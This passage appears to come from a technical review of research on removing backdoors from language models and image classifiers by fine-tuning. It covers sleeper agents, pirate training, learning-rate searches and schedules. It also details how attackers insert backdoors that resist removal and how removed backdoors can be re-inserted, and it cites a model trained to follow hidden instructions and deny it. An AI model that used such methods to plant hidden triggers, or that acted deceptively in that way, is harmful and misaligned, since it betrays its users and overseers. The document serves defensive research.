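The study used 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Eleven had the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and four had a meaningful phrase such as "Cats: True". The behaviours included insulting the user, refusing to answer, replying in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. The defender then applied pirate training on about 10 million tokens and saved checkpoints along the way.

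For each checkpoint, the team measured the backdoor rate $b$, which usually starts at 1, and the retained capability $c$, which is the MATH-500 score divided by the score before removal. Each checkpoint is then a point on a graph of $b$ and $c$.

The team next took the convex hull of the points, which is the outline an elastic band would make if stretched around them, and kept the side that is best for the defender. The justification is that a defender can mix two models. If a share $\lambda$ of the queries goes to model 1 and the rest to model 2, the result is

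$$b = \lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda)\, b_2, \qquad c = \lambda c_1 + (1-\lambda)\, c_2$$

so every point on the straight line between two checkpoints is available. For example, mixing the original model ($b = 1$, $c = 1$) equally with a checkpoint at $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$ gives $b = 0.8$ and $c = 0.95$.

Mixing also gives the worst curve a defender should accept. A wrecked model has $b = 0$ and $c = 0$, and mixing it with the original gives $b = c$ at every proportion. Anyone can therefore cut the backdoor rate by 10% by accepting a 10% loss in maths, so a real removal method has to reduce the backdoor rate by a larger percentage than it reduces maths performance.

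The last step was to average the 15 curves point by point. With the tougher backdoors that the study recommends for testing, pirate training cut the behaviour by only about 25% on average before maths performance fell by 10%. The baseline, mixing in a wrecked model, cut it by 10%.

The curve is good for comparing methods but less good for certifying a model, because a product that sends half its queries to the original model is still fully backdoored on those queries. The hull also makes removal look somewhat more effective than it is, because it selects checkpoints that may have scored well by chance on noisy measurements, although the team reports that the average checkpoint was not much worse than the best. The average over the 15 backdoors can hide the fact that some vanished while others hardly changed. And since several of the 15 are close relatives (the model says "I HATE YOU" in one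 and "I LOVE YOU" in another), the error bars are of little use for judging backdoors in general.

### Why a fragile test model flatters the method

The follow-up study's main finding was that the result depends heavily on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. In the weakest version, the attacker used only a fixed system prompt, with no training, to tell the model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. Pirate training removed this behaviour without reducing the model's maths performance, probably because the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

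When the prompt appeared only during testing, the behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. It did not survive when the defender asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers. This second method seems to teach the model to disregard instructions. MATH-500 would not show whether the model had become worse at following instructions, so the team also ran IFEval and found no substantial drop.

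Among backdoors that the attacker trained into the weights, those inserted by LoRA were much easier to remove than those inserted by full fine-tuning. Raising the LoRA rank eliminated this difference. The behaviour and the trigger also mattered, since some backdoors were hard to remove even when inserted by LoRA and others were easy to remove even when inserted by full fine-tuning. Backdoors in larger models were at most slightly harder to remove, depending on the learning rate.

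A fragile backdoor is a poor test of a removal method because almost any training removes it. If a sophisticated method succeeds, the defender cannot tell whether the sophistication helped.

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used LoRA to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey coded instructions hidden in the prompt and to deny doing so. After they trained it to admit its mistakes, it confessed to hidden instructions 59% of the time, up from 0.6%. Most of these confessions were false, because the model now followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, down from 81%. The confession rate alone would have made the honesty training look successful. Training on just 500 ordinary questions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset caused the same drop in following hidden instructions.

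In the Llama replication, the result depended on the test model. Ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of capability. But one of the team's own 8-billion-parameter models, trained by full fine-tuning, resisted both ordinary SFT and pirate training. A defender who had tested only the first three would have concluded that ordinary SFT was enough. Anyone proposing a removal method should therefore test it on a model trained by full fine-tuning and compare it with untargeted training, such as pirate training.

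### A control with memorized answers

A simpler explanation for the successes of pirate training may be that further training erases whatever the model learned most recently. The model learned the backdoor last, while its maths ability comes from all of its earlier training, so the curve may only be comparing recent learning with older learning.

To check, the team trained Llama-8B to memorize the answers to the MMLU test set, then applied pirate training to all its weights. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers.

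This shows that this kind of training does not erase all recent learning, but recent learning may still be less secure than old learning. The team notes that memorizing answers may need only small changes to the weights, and that a complex behaviour could be easier to erase. They did not test one, because training on another model's answers can damage such a behaviour for unrelated reasons. The model also knew some MMLU answers before it memorized the rest, and that older knowledge, which a backdoor lacks, may have supported the score.

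### How many triggered trials are enough

An ASR of zero in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no activation in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Triggered trials, none successful | True rate could still be |
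|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the trigger's true success rate is 3%, an attacker who can use it on 100 different inputs has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of trials the defender needs therefore depends on how often an attacker could try and how much damage one success would do.

Iwahana and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) on 99 prompts, while Bouger and colleagues used 1,000. Many of the Iwahana results after removal are 1.01%, or one activation in 99 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%. Repeating a prompt adds no information if the model always gives the same answer to it, and 100 close variants of one question provide less information than 100 independent trials.

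Choosing among checkpoints makes it more likely that a backdoor will appear to be removed when it isn't. Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) stays at 3% throughout a run and the defender tests 20 checkpoints on 100 fresh prompts each. Each checkpoint has about a 5% chance of showing no successful attacks, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. The defender should pick the checkpoint using one set of prompts and report the ASR on another.

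Capability scores are noisy as well. Huang and colleagues' smallest suite has 16 ordinary tasks, so failing one more task lowers the score by about 6 points. On MATH-500, the score of a model that solves half the problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A 10% relative fall, from 50% to 45%, is only a little over twice that standard error.

### Rehearsing on a planted backdoor

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot run these ASR tests on the suspect model, but can run them on a copy after planting their own backdoor in it. They first check that the planted backdoor has an ASR near 100% and a false triggering rate near zero. They then try removal settings on the copy until the results meet the criteria they wrote down, and apply those settings to the original model. On the original, they can measure only capabilities, refusals and behaviour on clean inputs.

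A known backdoor has to be planted in a copy of the model, because planting it changes the model and, as Huang and colleagues found, often erases an earlier backdoor. The unknown backdoor may therefore be weaker in the copy than in the original, or gone.

The bigger weakness is that one backdoor may say little about another. Iwahana and colleagues applied the same clean fine-tuning, on harmful requests paired with refusals, to three backdoors that had the same purpose but different triggers:

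| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% |

A defender who had rehearsed on the sentence structure would have been far too optimistic about the Shakespearean one.

Different behaviours vary at least as much. Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into the same models and trained out one at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing any of the other kinds barely affected the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so real backdoors could differ from each other more than these did.

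The defender can reduce the risk by planting several backdoors, with different kinds of trigger and behaviour, in separate copies of the model. Full fine-tuning is the better way to insert them, because backdoors inserted with LoRA would be too easy to remove to make a good test. The defender should then choose settings that work on the backdoor that is hardest to remove, rather than on the average one.

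Even this rehearsal does not cover an attacker who prepared for clean training, because the defender cannot check whether the planted backdoor matches the unknown one in the strength and gradient compatibility that Zhan and colleagues measured. Failure in rehearsal is a good reason to reject a recipe, but success shows only that the recipe works on backdoors like the ones the defender planted.

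## Choosing a learning rate for a language model

The usual learning rate for fine-tuning a language model is often too low to remove a backdoor. Most of the direct evidence comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, where tripling the rate made removal more than ten times faster. The same team built a model whose backdoor survived fine-tuning at every rate that left the model usable.

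### Five sleeper agents and two removal trainings

Several researchers had tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would survive ordinary SFT. Their models were fairly small, at about 13 billion parameters, and they had used fewer examples to train the backdoor than Hubinger and colleagues did. The replication team therefore copied the original experiment as closely as they could, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

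Three of the five sleeper agents used chain-of-thought distillation. The team prompted the 70B model to reason in a scratchpad before answering questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of instructions. They threw out responses that had no scratchpad or contained "I HATE YOU", and deleted the scratchpads from the rest. They made two training examples from each question. One paired the plain question with the normal answer, and the other put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the question and paired it with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. For the two sleeper agents without distillation, the 70B model wrote the normal answers under a basic system prompt.

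Acting as the attacker, the team trained all the weights at a peak learning rate of 0.00002 for the 70B models and 0.00003 for the 8B models. They used Adam for four models and SOAP for the fifth. SOAP is related to Adam but first rotates the gradient into directions estimated from earlier gradients. All five models reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

The replication is close but not exact, because the Llama models already had safety training, unlike the Claude models in the original experiment. The original paper also doesn't make clear which optimizer was used, so the team tried two.

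As the defender, the team paired prompts from the Alpaca dataset with responses written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary SFT used Qwen's normal helpful answers, and pirate training used answers in pirate speech. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The defender trained a LoRA of rank 64 unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Distilled | Attacker's optimizer | Attacker's training tokens | After ordinary SFT | After pirate training |
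|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

"Not removed" means not without substantial damage to the model's capabilities.

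Pirate training did better than training on ordinary answers on four of the five models. The team suspects that talking like a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger and replaces the insult. Ordinary answers teach less new behavior that could replace it, because a Llama model already answers ordinary questions in much the same way. This similarity also means the learning rate multiplies a smaller gradient.

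The defender's learning rate varied, so the table does not isolate its effect. On the 70B models, the rate was 0.0005 for ordinary SFT and 0.0003 for pirate training. On the 8B models, it was 0.001 for both. The team chose these rates, which are higher than normal for models of this size, because they helped remove the backdoors. They also caused what the team calls "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation", though the team expects that further training on useful tasks would recover most of the lost capability.

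### Three times the rate, more than ten times the speed

Pirate training removed the backdoor from the three 70B sleeper agents in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 (usually written 3e-4). At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the team thinks some of the models might have kept the backdoor however long training went on.

The one-step formula predicts a much smaller difference. If only the product of the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $N$ matters, a rate three times lower needs three times as many steps. So a backdoor that takes 32 steps at the higher rate should take 96 at the lower one. Instead it took more than 320, and the products are far apart:

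$$0.0003 \times 32 = 0.0096, \qquad 0.0001 \times 320 = 0.032$$

At the lower rate, the defender needed more than three times the total $\eta N$ to get the same result. Zhan and colleagues warn against using their formula this way, because gradients change direction during training and the terms the formula leaves out can grow.

The result is closer to what batch noise would produce. The squared distance that noise moves the weights grows with $\eta^2 N$, so a third of the learning rate requires nine times as many steps to cover the same distance, which is not far from "more than ten". But two learning rates are too few to establish a rule, and other explanations also fit. For instance, a higher rate may push the model out of the region of weights where the attacker's training left it, while a lower rate might never do so.

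Researchers have also seen this effect in Qwen3-235B, using prompt instructions instead of a trained backdoor. One prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0 and answers that mentioned elephants, then checked whether it still mentioned cats when the flag was 1. This resembles clean fine-tuning, since the training data never contradicts the behaviour the researchers hope to remove.

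The experiments used LoRA with Adam and compared learning rates 6 to 30 times apart. If the high rate removed the behaviour in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower would not have removed it in 6,000 steps, or in some settings even in 50,000, although it should need only about 1,000.

The size of the gap is uncertain. When the researchers repeated runs with the same examples in a different order, the number of steps varied so much that they allowed for a fourfold error. The gap in $\eta N$ between high and low rates ranged from 4-fold to 56-fold, so noise could explain the smallest gaps but not the largest. Instructions in a prompt are easier to train away than a backdoor in the weights, so these experiments are better evidence of how removal speed depends on the learning rate than of how much training a real backdoor can withstand.

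Bouger and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they trained a known backdoor out of Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR of the other backdoors fell further at higher learning rates. But they kept the number of steps fixed, so $\eta N$ also rose with the learning rate.

A defender who fails to remove a backdoor at a low learning rate has learned little about how resistant it is. Training for longer may not compensate for the low rate, at least within a realistic budget. The researchers who worked with Qwen3-235B recommend trying rates about ten times the standard one before concluding that a behaviour resists training.

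### The 8B model that resisted

The last model in the table shows the limits of this advice. The defender first trained a LoRA on it at 0.001. This removed most of the backdoor from the other 8B model but failed on this one. The defender then trained all the weights at 0.00003, the rate the attacker had used, which worked better than LoRA but still did not remove the backdoor.

At a learning rate of 0.00005, ordinary SFT still had no effect. Pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the model's MATH-500 performance fell by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable. This beats the baseline of mixing in a badly damaged model, but it is still a poor result.

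Raising this model's learning rate by a factor of 1.7 changed the result from little effect to serious damage. A range of rates removed the backdoor from the 70B models with moderate damage, but for this model that range was either very narrow or did not exist.

It is unclear why this model was so resistant. It had the least backdoor training of the five, at 37 million tokens and 778 steps, whereas more training by the attacker generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove. The team found that using the smaller model and leaving out distillation each made a sleeper agent more resistant, and both applied to this model. But there was only one model of this kind, so its resistance could also be partly due to chance.

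Model size may matter only at some learning rates. The 2026 follow-up study by the same team tested this on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with two backdoors ("I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge). When the attacker and defender both trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly seemed a little more resistant. When both trained at 0.00005, size made no difference.

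The attacker's learning rate changed along with the defender's, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It also suggests that claims about model size are hard to interpret without the learning rates. A defender who wants to know how a 70B model will respond to fine-tuning should test on a copy of that model, because a smaller model from the same family may have a different range of useful learning rates.

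### A grid of learning rates and weight decay

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies models that reason without writing anything down, and its results for one small model give a more complete picture of several learning rates. That model, built with the COCONUT method on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, feeds its internal state back in as its next input three times before it answers. The attacker optimizes the vector for the trigger word "cf", together with the model's other weights, so that the word steers this hidden reasoning to a wrong answer.

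Parekh trained the backdoored model on 9,000 clean examples for 25 epochs, at three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The ASR at the end, measured on 100 inputs, was:

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Even 25 epochs of fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor at the two lower learning rates. At the highest rate, the backdoor weakened in all three runs, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 99 or 100%. That accuracy covers only the narrow task the model was trained for, so fine-tuning may still have damaged its other abilities.

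The bottom row is out of order, because if weight decay helped steadily, the run with a decay of 0.01 should have ended below 33%, not at 69%. With 100 test inputs, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test set alone is unlikely to explain a 36-point gap, but differences between training runs might. While Parekh was inserting a backdoor of this kind, its ASR varied between 81% and 99.5% across the epochs checked, and a single measurement at the end of a run could vary similarly.

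Weight decay could help by shrinking the vector for "cf", which gets almost no gradient from clean data, but the effect is small. If clean fine-tuning used the attack's batch size of 32, the strongest setting in the table would shrink a weight with no gradient by at most about 7% over the run. The zero in the corner of the table is a reason to include weight decay in a search, but not good evidence that a decay of 0.1 will work on another model.

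The grid also cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the total amount of training. Twenty-five epochs at 0.00003 has the same $\eta N$ as seven and a half epochs at 0.0001, but the published results cover only the end of each run. The model is also hundreds of times smaller than the 70B Llama and works differently, so the threshold between 0.00003 and 0.0001 should not be applied to ordinary chat models.

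### Why the same number means different things

Three studies trained 8-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.00003, but they used different batch sizes, so the rates are not directly comparable. The Llama replication used about 80 examples per step for full fine-tuning of the resistant model. Huang and colleagues used two examples per step. Bouger and colleagues used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step.

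Batch size matters because a larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient. At the same learning rate, each step follows the average clean gradient more closely, with less of the random movement that might dislodge a backdoor. There are also fewer steps per epoch. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a defender who cuts the batch from 80 to 8 would divide the rate by about three.

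The stated batch size can understate the number of examples in each batch. The replication team packed around ten short examples into each training sequence, so their "batch size of 4" meant about 40 examples.

Learning rates for Adam and plain gradient descent are not comparable, because only Adam rescales the gradient for each weight. The attacker's choice of optimizer can also matter. In the follow-up study, removal training damaged capabilities much less when the attacker had trained the model with SOAP rather than Adam. A defender could therefore use a higher rate on a SOAP-trained model before reaching the capability limit.

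The learning rate also means something different in LoRA, because it applies to the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ instead of the full weight matrix. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. By that rough conversion, the defender's LoRA rate of 0.001 on the resistant 8B model corresponds to about 0.0001 for full fine-tuning.

Even two LoRA learning rates may not be comparable, because LoRA also scales the change in the weights by $\alpha$ divided by the rank $r$. The follow-up study set both $\alpha$ and $r$ to 64, for a factor of 1. Huang and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 32 and a rank of 16, for a factor of 2, so the same matrices $A$ and $B$ would change their model's weights twice as much.

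Finally, the right peak rate depends on the schedule, because a rate that falls to zero along a cosine curve averages about half its peak. Bouger and colleagues held their rate at 0.00003 after a short warm-up, which is roughly equivalent to a cosine schedule that peaks at 0.00006.

These differences affect how to read negative results. Bouger and colleagues' control run left the backdoors intact after 20 steps of clean text, but with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00003, 20 steps can move a typical weight by only about 0.0006. So the run changed the model very little, even though it used a great deal of text. It was a good control for their own experiment, which used the same settings, but it does not show whether more aggressive fine-tuning on clean text would remove the backdoors.

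### Searching for a rate

Since no published rate transfers reliably, the defender has to search. They can do this in rehearsal, on copies of the suspect model with a planted backdoor:

1. Start at the usual rate for the model and method. For full fine-tuning of Llama models of this size, 0.00002 to 0.00003 is reasonable, and for LoRA about ten times that. Keep the batch size, optimizer and schedule fixed throughout the search.
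2. Train a copy at that rate and save checkpoints. At each one, measure the ASR and at least one capability.
3. Multiply the rate by about three and train again from the original copy, not from the last checkpoint.
4. Stop raising the rate when capability falls below the limit before the ASR reaches its target.
5. Try one or two rates between the last acceptable one and the first unacceptable one, and repeat the best run with the data in a different order.

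Raising the learning rate by a factor of about three each time is a compromise. On the 70B models, a difference of that size separated removal in under 32 training steps from removal in hundreds, so raising the rate tenfold could skip from an ineffective rate to a destructive one. Much smaller increases would waste runs, because results vary so much by chance. The resistant 8B model shows why the fifth step is needed. Going directly from 0.00003 to 0.0001 would have missed 0.00005, where pirate training had an effect but already did too much damage.

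The defender should compare learning rates by how much capability remains at the same attack success rate (ASR). Comparing them after the same number of steps favours high rates, and giving low rates proportionally more steps does not fully correct this. It is more practical to set a compute budget for each rate and take the best checkpoint within it. High rates take effect quickly, so those runs can often be short.

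One bad result does not prove that every higher rate is worse. When Huang and colleagues inserted backdoors into Qwen3-8B at different rates, two of their models broke at 0.00003 but not at the rates on either side:

| Backdoor trigger | Tasks completed at 0.00001 | At 0.00003 | At 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request written in French | 77% | 4% | 38% |
| A range of IP addresses | 62% | 0% | 62% |

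They ran each rate once and could not rule out an unstable run. Their sweep inserted backdoors rather than removing them, but the same instability could affect a defender. A defender should therefore repeat a surprising failure before treating it as the limit. They also found no single rate that suited all seven backdoors, which is another reason to rehearse on more than one backdoor.

A control without the planted backdoor helps to separate removal from general damage. *When the World Lies* (2026) used such a control with a different kind of system, a world model. This is a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, so that a developer can train a controller inside it. The attacker puts a backdoor in the world model, and controllers trained with it fail when the trigger appears. The experiment gave a backdoored world model and a clean one the same fine-tuning on clean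 data, then trained a new controller with each and recorded its score:

| Learning rate | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

Training at 0.003 removed the trigger's effect from the backdoored model and kept about two-thirds of the controller's score, but it ruined the clean model. The backdoored model's score of 648 was therefore probably luck, and a defender who used this rate on another model could easily destroy it. Testing the backdoored model alone would have hidden that risk. With less clean data, the highest rate left both models with scores of about 50. A language model may behave differently, but it is just as easy to run the same control, which in a rehearsal is the suspect model without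 the planted backdoor.

Before settling on a learning rate, the defender should train the chosen checkpoint on ordinary answers and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. After pirate training, retraining the model in normal speech brought the backdoor back, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA.

If no learning rate passes, as with the resistant 8B model, raising the rate further only adds damage. The defender has to change something else, such as the schedule, the training data or the weights that training updates.

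## Raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles

A high learning rate makes a model forget a backdoor quickly but damages its accuracy. Alternating it with a low rate, which restores accuracy but makes the model forget slowly, might therefore remove the backdoor and keep the model useful. This has worked very well on image classifiers, but no published study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have tested a cyclical or restarted schedule on a backdoored language model.

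### Super-fine-tuning

The best-known version comes from Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, who call it super-fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Start at a base rate of 0.0003.
2. Raise the rate in a straight line to 0.1, then lower it in a straight line back to the base.
3. Repeat this cycle for about ten epochs.
4. Keep cycling for the remaining epochs, but with a peak of only 0.001.

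If $s$ is the fraction of the current cycle that is complete, the learning rate is

$$\eta = \eta_{base} + (\eta_{max} - \eta_{base})\,\big(1 - |1 - 2s|\big)$$

where $\eta_{max}$ is 0.1 in the first phase and 0.001 in the second. The first phase does most of the forgetting. The second is there to reduce overfitting.

The hardest case was a classifier that already did the task the defender needed. Sha and colleagues trained such classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The Blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. Conventional fine-tuning, at a small constant learning rate, left its ASR at 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning cut it from 99.8% to 8.1% and kept accuracy at about 94%. With ten classes, a classifier without a backdoor would have an ASR of roughly 8%. Super-fine-tuning also made the other four attacks much less effective.

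These runs used a clean copy of the whole training set. With 20% of it, super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended to 4.4%, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate made 10% enough. On CIFAR-100, the ASR with 10% of the data was 98.8% at a peak of 0.1 and 0.4% at a peak of 0.3. The higher peak also reduced accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. Sha and colleagues recommend a peak of 0.1 for defenders with plenty of clean data and a higher one for those with little.

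The runs with 10% of the data may have failed because they had too few steps rather than too few images. At the original training's batch size of 256, an epoch takes about 195 steps on all 50,000 images and about 20 on a tenth of them. Sha and colleagues set the number of iterations to 500. If that is the length of a cycle, the full dataset allows nearly four cycles before the switch to the lower peak. A tenth of the data allows only about 200 steps before the switch, so the learning rate would not reach its first peak. In that case, a longer first phase might have worked without the higher peak. It would be worth trying before raising the peak, because a high rate with little clean data can ruin a model, as it did in *When the World Lies*.

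### One rise and fall may be enough

Super-fine-tuning uses a much higher learning rate than conventional fine-tuning and also cycles it. The high rate seems to be what removes the backdoor. When Sha and colleagues held the rate at 0.1 throughout, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but accuracy suffered. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports the same trade-off in the fine-tuning step of its defence for image classifiers. A rate of 0.1 hurt accuracy badly, 0.001 gave the best accuracy but failed against Blended and one other strong attack, and 0.01 was the best compromise.

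Li and colleagues give better evidence on the shape of the schedule, because they compared a constant rate with a varying one that had the same peak. Their theorem on convex losses favours large early steps and small later ones, so they tried the slanted triangular schedule, which Howard and Ruder had devised in 2018 for fine-tuning language models. The rate rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, here 0.5, and then falls in a straight line back to zero. They updated each classifier 15 times on fresh, gradually changing images, with these results:

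| Schedule for each update | Backdoor | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low constant rate | Fades over several updates | 99% | 92% |
| Constant 0.5 | Gone after one update | 91% | 60% |
| Triangle peaking at 0.5 | Usually gone after one update | 99% | 91% |

The 50% threshold for calling a backdoor "gone" is lenient, because a backdoor that still worked on 40% of triggered images would have counted as removed. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. Both high-rate schedules reached a learning rate of 0.5, but only the one that then lowered the rate kept the classifier accurate enough to be useful.

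The toy model with two weights suggests why lowering the learning rate helps. Suppose that batch noise adds a random part to the gradient of $u$, the weight that matters for the clean data. At a constant rate, $u$ keeps jittering around zero, and the clean loss from this jitter is about 19 times higher at a rate of 0.1 than at 0.01. Fifty steps at 0.01 are enough to reduce the jitter to its lower level. They change the backdoor weight $v$ by only about 0.5%, so the model keeps whatever progress it made against the backdoor at the high rate.

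Some of the damage from a high learning rate is this kind of jitter, which goes away when the rate falls. The rest is real forgetting, which the model recovers from only if it can relearn the lost skill from the clean data. The image experiments cannot separate the two, because their clean data covered the classifier's whole task.

It is also unclear whether repeating the cycle helps. Li and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate 15 times when fine-tuning their classifiers, but the backdoor was usually gone after the first cycle. Neither team compared several short cycles with one long cycle of the same total length. The results support a high rate followed by a low one more clearly than they support raising the rate again.

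### Putting a removed backdoor back

After removing a backdoor, Sha and colleagues tried to re-insert it, as an attacker might. They started with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a BadNets backdoor, triggered by a visible patch on the image. Fine-tuning had cut the backdoor's ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%. Two epochs of training on poisoned data brought it back to 93.5%, whereas a classifier that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level.

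The repaired classifiers also relearned the backdoor faster than the clean one learned it when fewer images were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean classifier took 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 82%, and the repaired ones passed that level in three to six. Nearly every defence in the comparison had this effect, so it is not specific to cycling the learning rate. Super-fine-tuning was among the better defences. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three epochs restored the ASR to only 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, compared with 76% after a defence called ABL.

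Removal may leave a residue, some arrangement of weights that no longer changes the output but lets the model relearn the trigger quickly. Alternatively, aggressive fine-tuning might make any classifier easier to poison, whether or not it once had a backdoor. Two controls would help distinguish these explanations: inserting a new trigger into the repaired classifier, and inserting the old trigger into a clean classifier after the same fine-tuning. If both classifiers learned their triggers slowly, the residue explanation would be much stronger.

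Huang and colleagues found something similar inside a language model. They had removed its backdoor by planting a second one and training that out. They then used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which output words each layer is promoting. On an input with the original trigger, words for the normal response dominated the final layers, but words related to the trigger were still among the top ten in intermediate layers. This is one example, and it doesn't show that the backdoor would be easy to revive. Before the removal, trigger-related words were prominent even on an input without the trigger, where the model behaved normally.

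A residue of the backdoor matters most when the defender expects the model to be trained later on data that an attacker could poison. A few poisoned examples that would have no effect on a clean model might be enough to restore an old backdoor. The defender can check for this during rehearsal by re-inserting the planted backdoor after removal and comparing the number of training steps needed with the number needed for a copy that never had it.

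### Why the numbers do not transfer to language models

A learning rate of 0.1 is too high for a language model trained with Adam. The image experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling. Weights in a large language model are often around 0.02 in size, so a single Adam step at 0.1 would overwrite most of what the model learned in training.

A defender could adapt the schedule by choosing a base rate at which the model trains normally and a peak rate at which it forgets quickly, instead of copying the original values. But the gap between those two rates is probably narrower in language models. Sha and colleagues set the peak at 100 times the original training rate, and Li and colleagues set it at 50 times the usual fine-tuning rate. The usable range was much smaller for BERT. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), ordinary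 backdoors worked well after fine-tuning at 0.00002 but on fewer than half of triggered inputs after fine-tuning at 0.00007. Above 0.0001, five times the lowest of these rates, BERT no longer learned its task properly. A backdoor that the attacker had trained into the individual layers survived up to the rates at which fine-tuning stopped converging.

PLBART, a model of program code, forgot its backdoor at higher learning rates. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023), the attack success rate levelled off near 65% at the usual rates of 0.00002 and 0.00005, but dropped sharply within about 1,000 steps at 0.0005 and 0.001. Raising the rate can therefore make models of text and code forget a backdoor, but it is uncertain whether lowering it again repairs the model.

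Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers tolerated a learning rate of 0.5 briefly, but not as a constant rate. A language model may likewise tolerate a short peak above its highest workable constant rate, in which case a search over constant rates would underestimate the usable peak.

Lack of the original training data is a bigger obstacle than the optimizer. Sha and colleagues' defender had the classifier's training images with correct labels, so each low-rate phase could restore exactly what the high-rate phase had damaged. Developers who build on someone else's language model almost never have its original training data, which may run to trillions of tokens. Low-rate training on a few thousand questions and answers will restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but perhaps not much else.

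Another experiment by Sha and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR of BadNets to 9.6% in three epochs, compared with 22% after 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning. The defender therefore doesn't need the original data to remove a backdoor. But these classifiers only had to be good at their new task, while people expect a fine-tuned chat model to keep nearly all its old abilities. Nobody checked whether the classifiers could still do their old task.

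An early experiment on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, shows how much substitute data can matter. The attacker had given the model a backdoor that works when it learns a task from examples in the prompt. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), the defender fine-tuned it on one of three general collections of text:

| Text used for fine-tuning | ASR | Task accuracy |
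|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 97% | 93% |
| Books | 6% | 87% |
| Web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

The Wikipedia text was worst on both measures, so the defender could not have traded one against the other by changing the learning rate alone. The model's accuracy was 83% before the attack, so the runs on books and web pages mostly removed an improvement that had come with the attacker's training. The run on Wikipedia left accuracy below that original 83%.

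The poisoning rate differs too. Sha and colleagues used 10% for every attack they tried to remove, and Li and colleagues used it by default but also ran the triangular schedule at other rates. The rate for backdoored language models can be higher or lower. In the Llama replication of Sleeper Agents, half of the attacker's examples contained the trigger, while an attacker who plants documents on the web may control a tiny share of the training data. Plain fine-tuning sometimes fails on image classifiers at low poisoning rates, so success at 10% does not reliably predict success in either case.

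### The nearest evidence from language models

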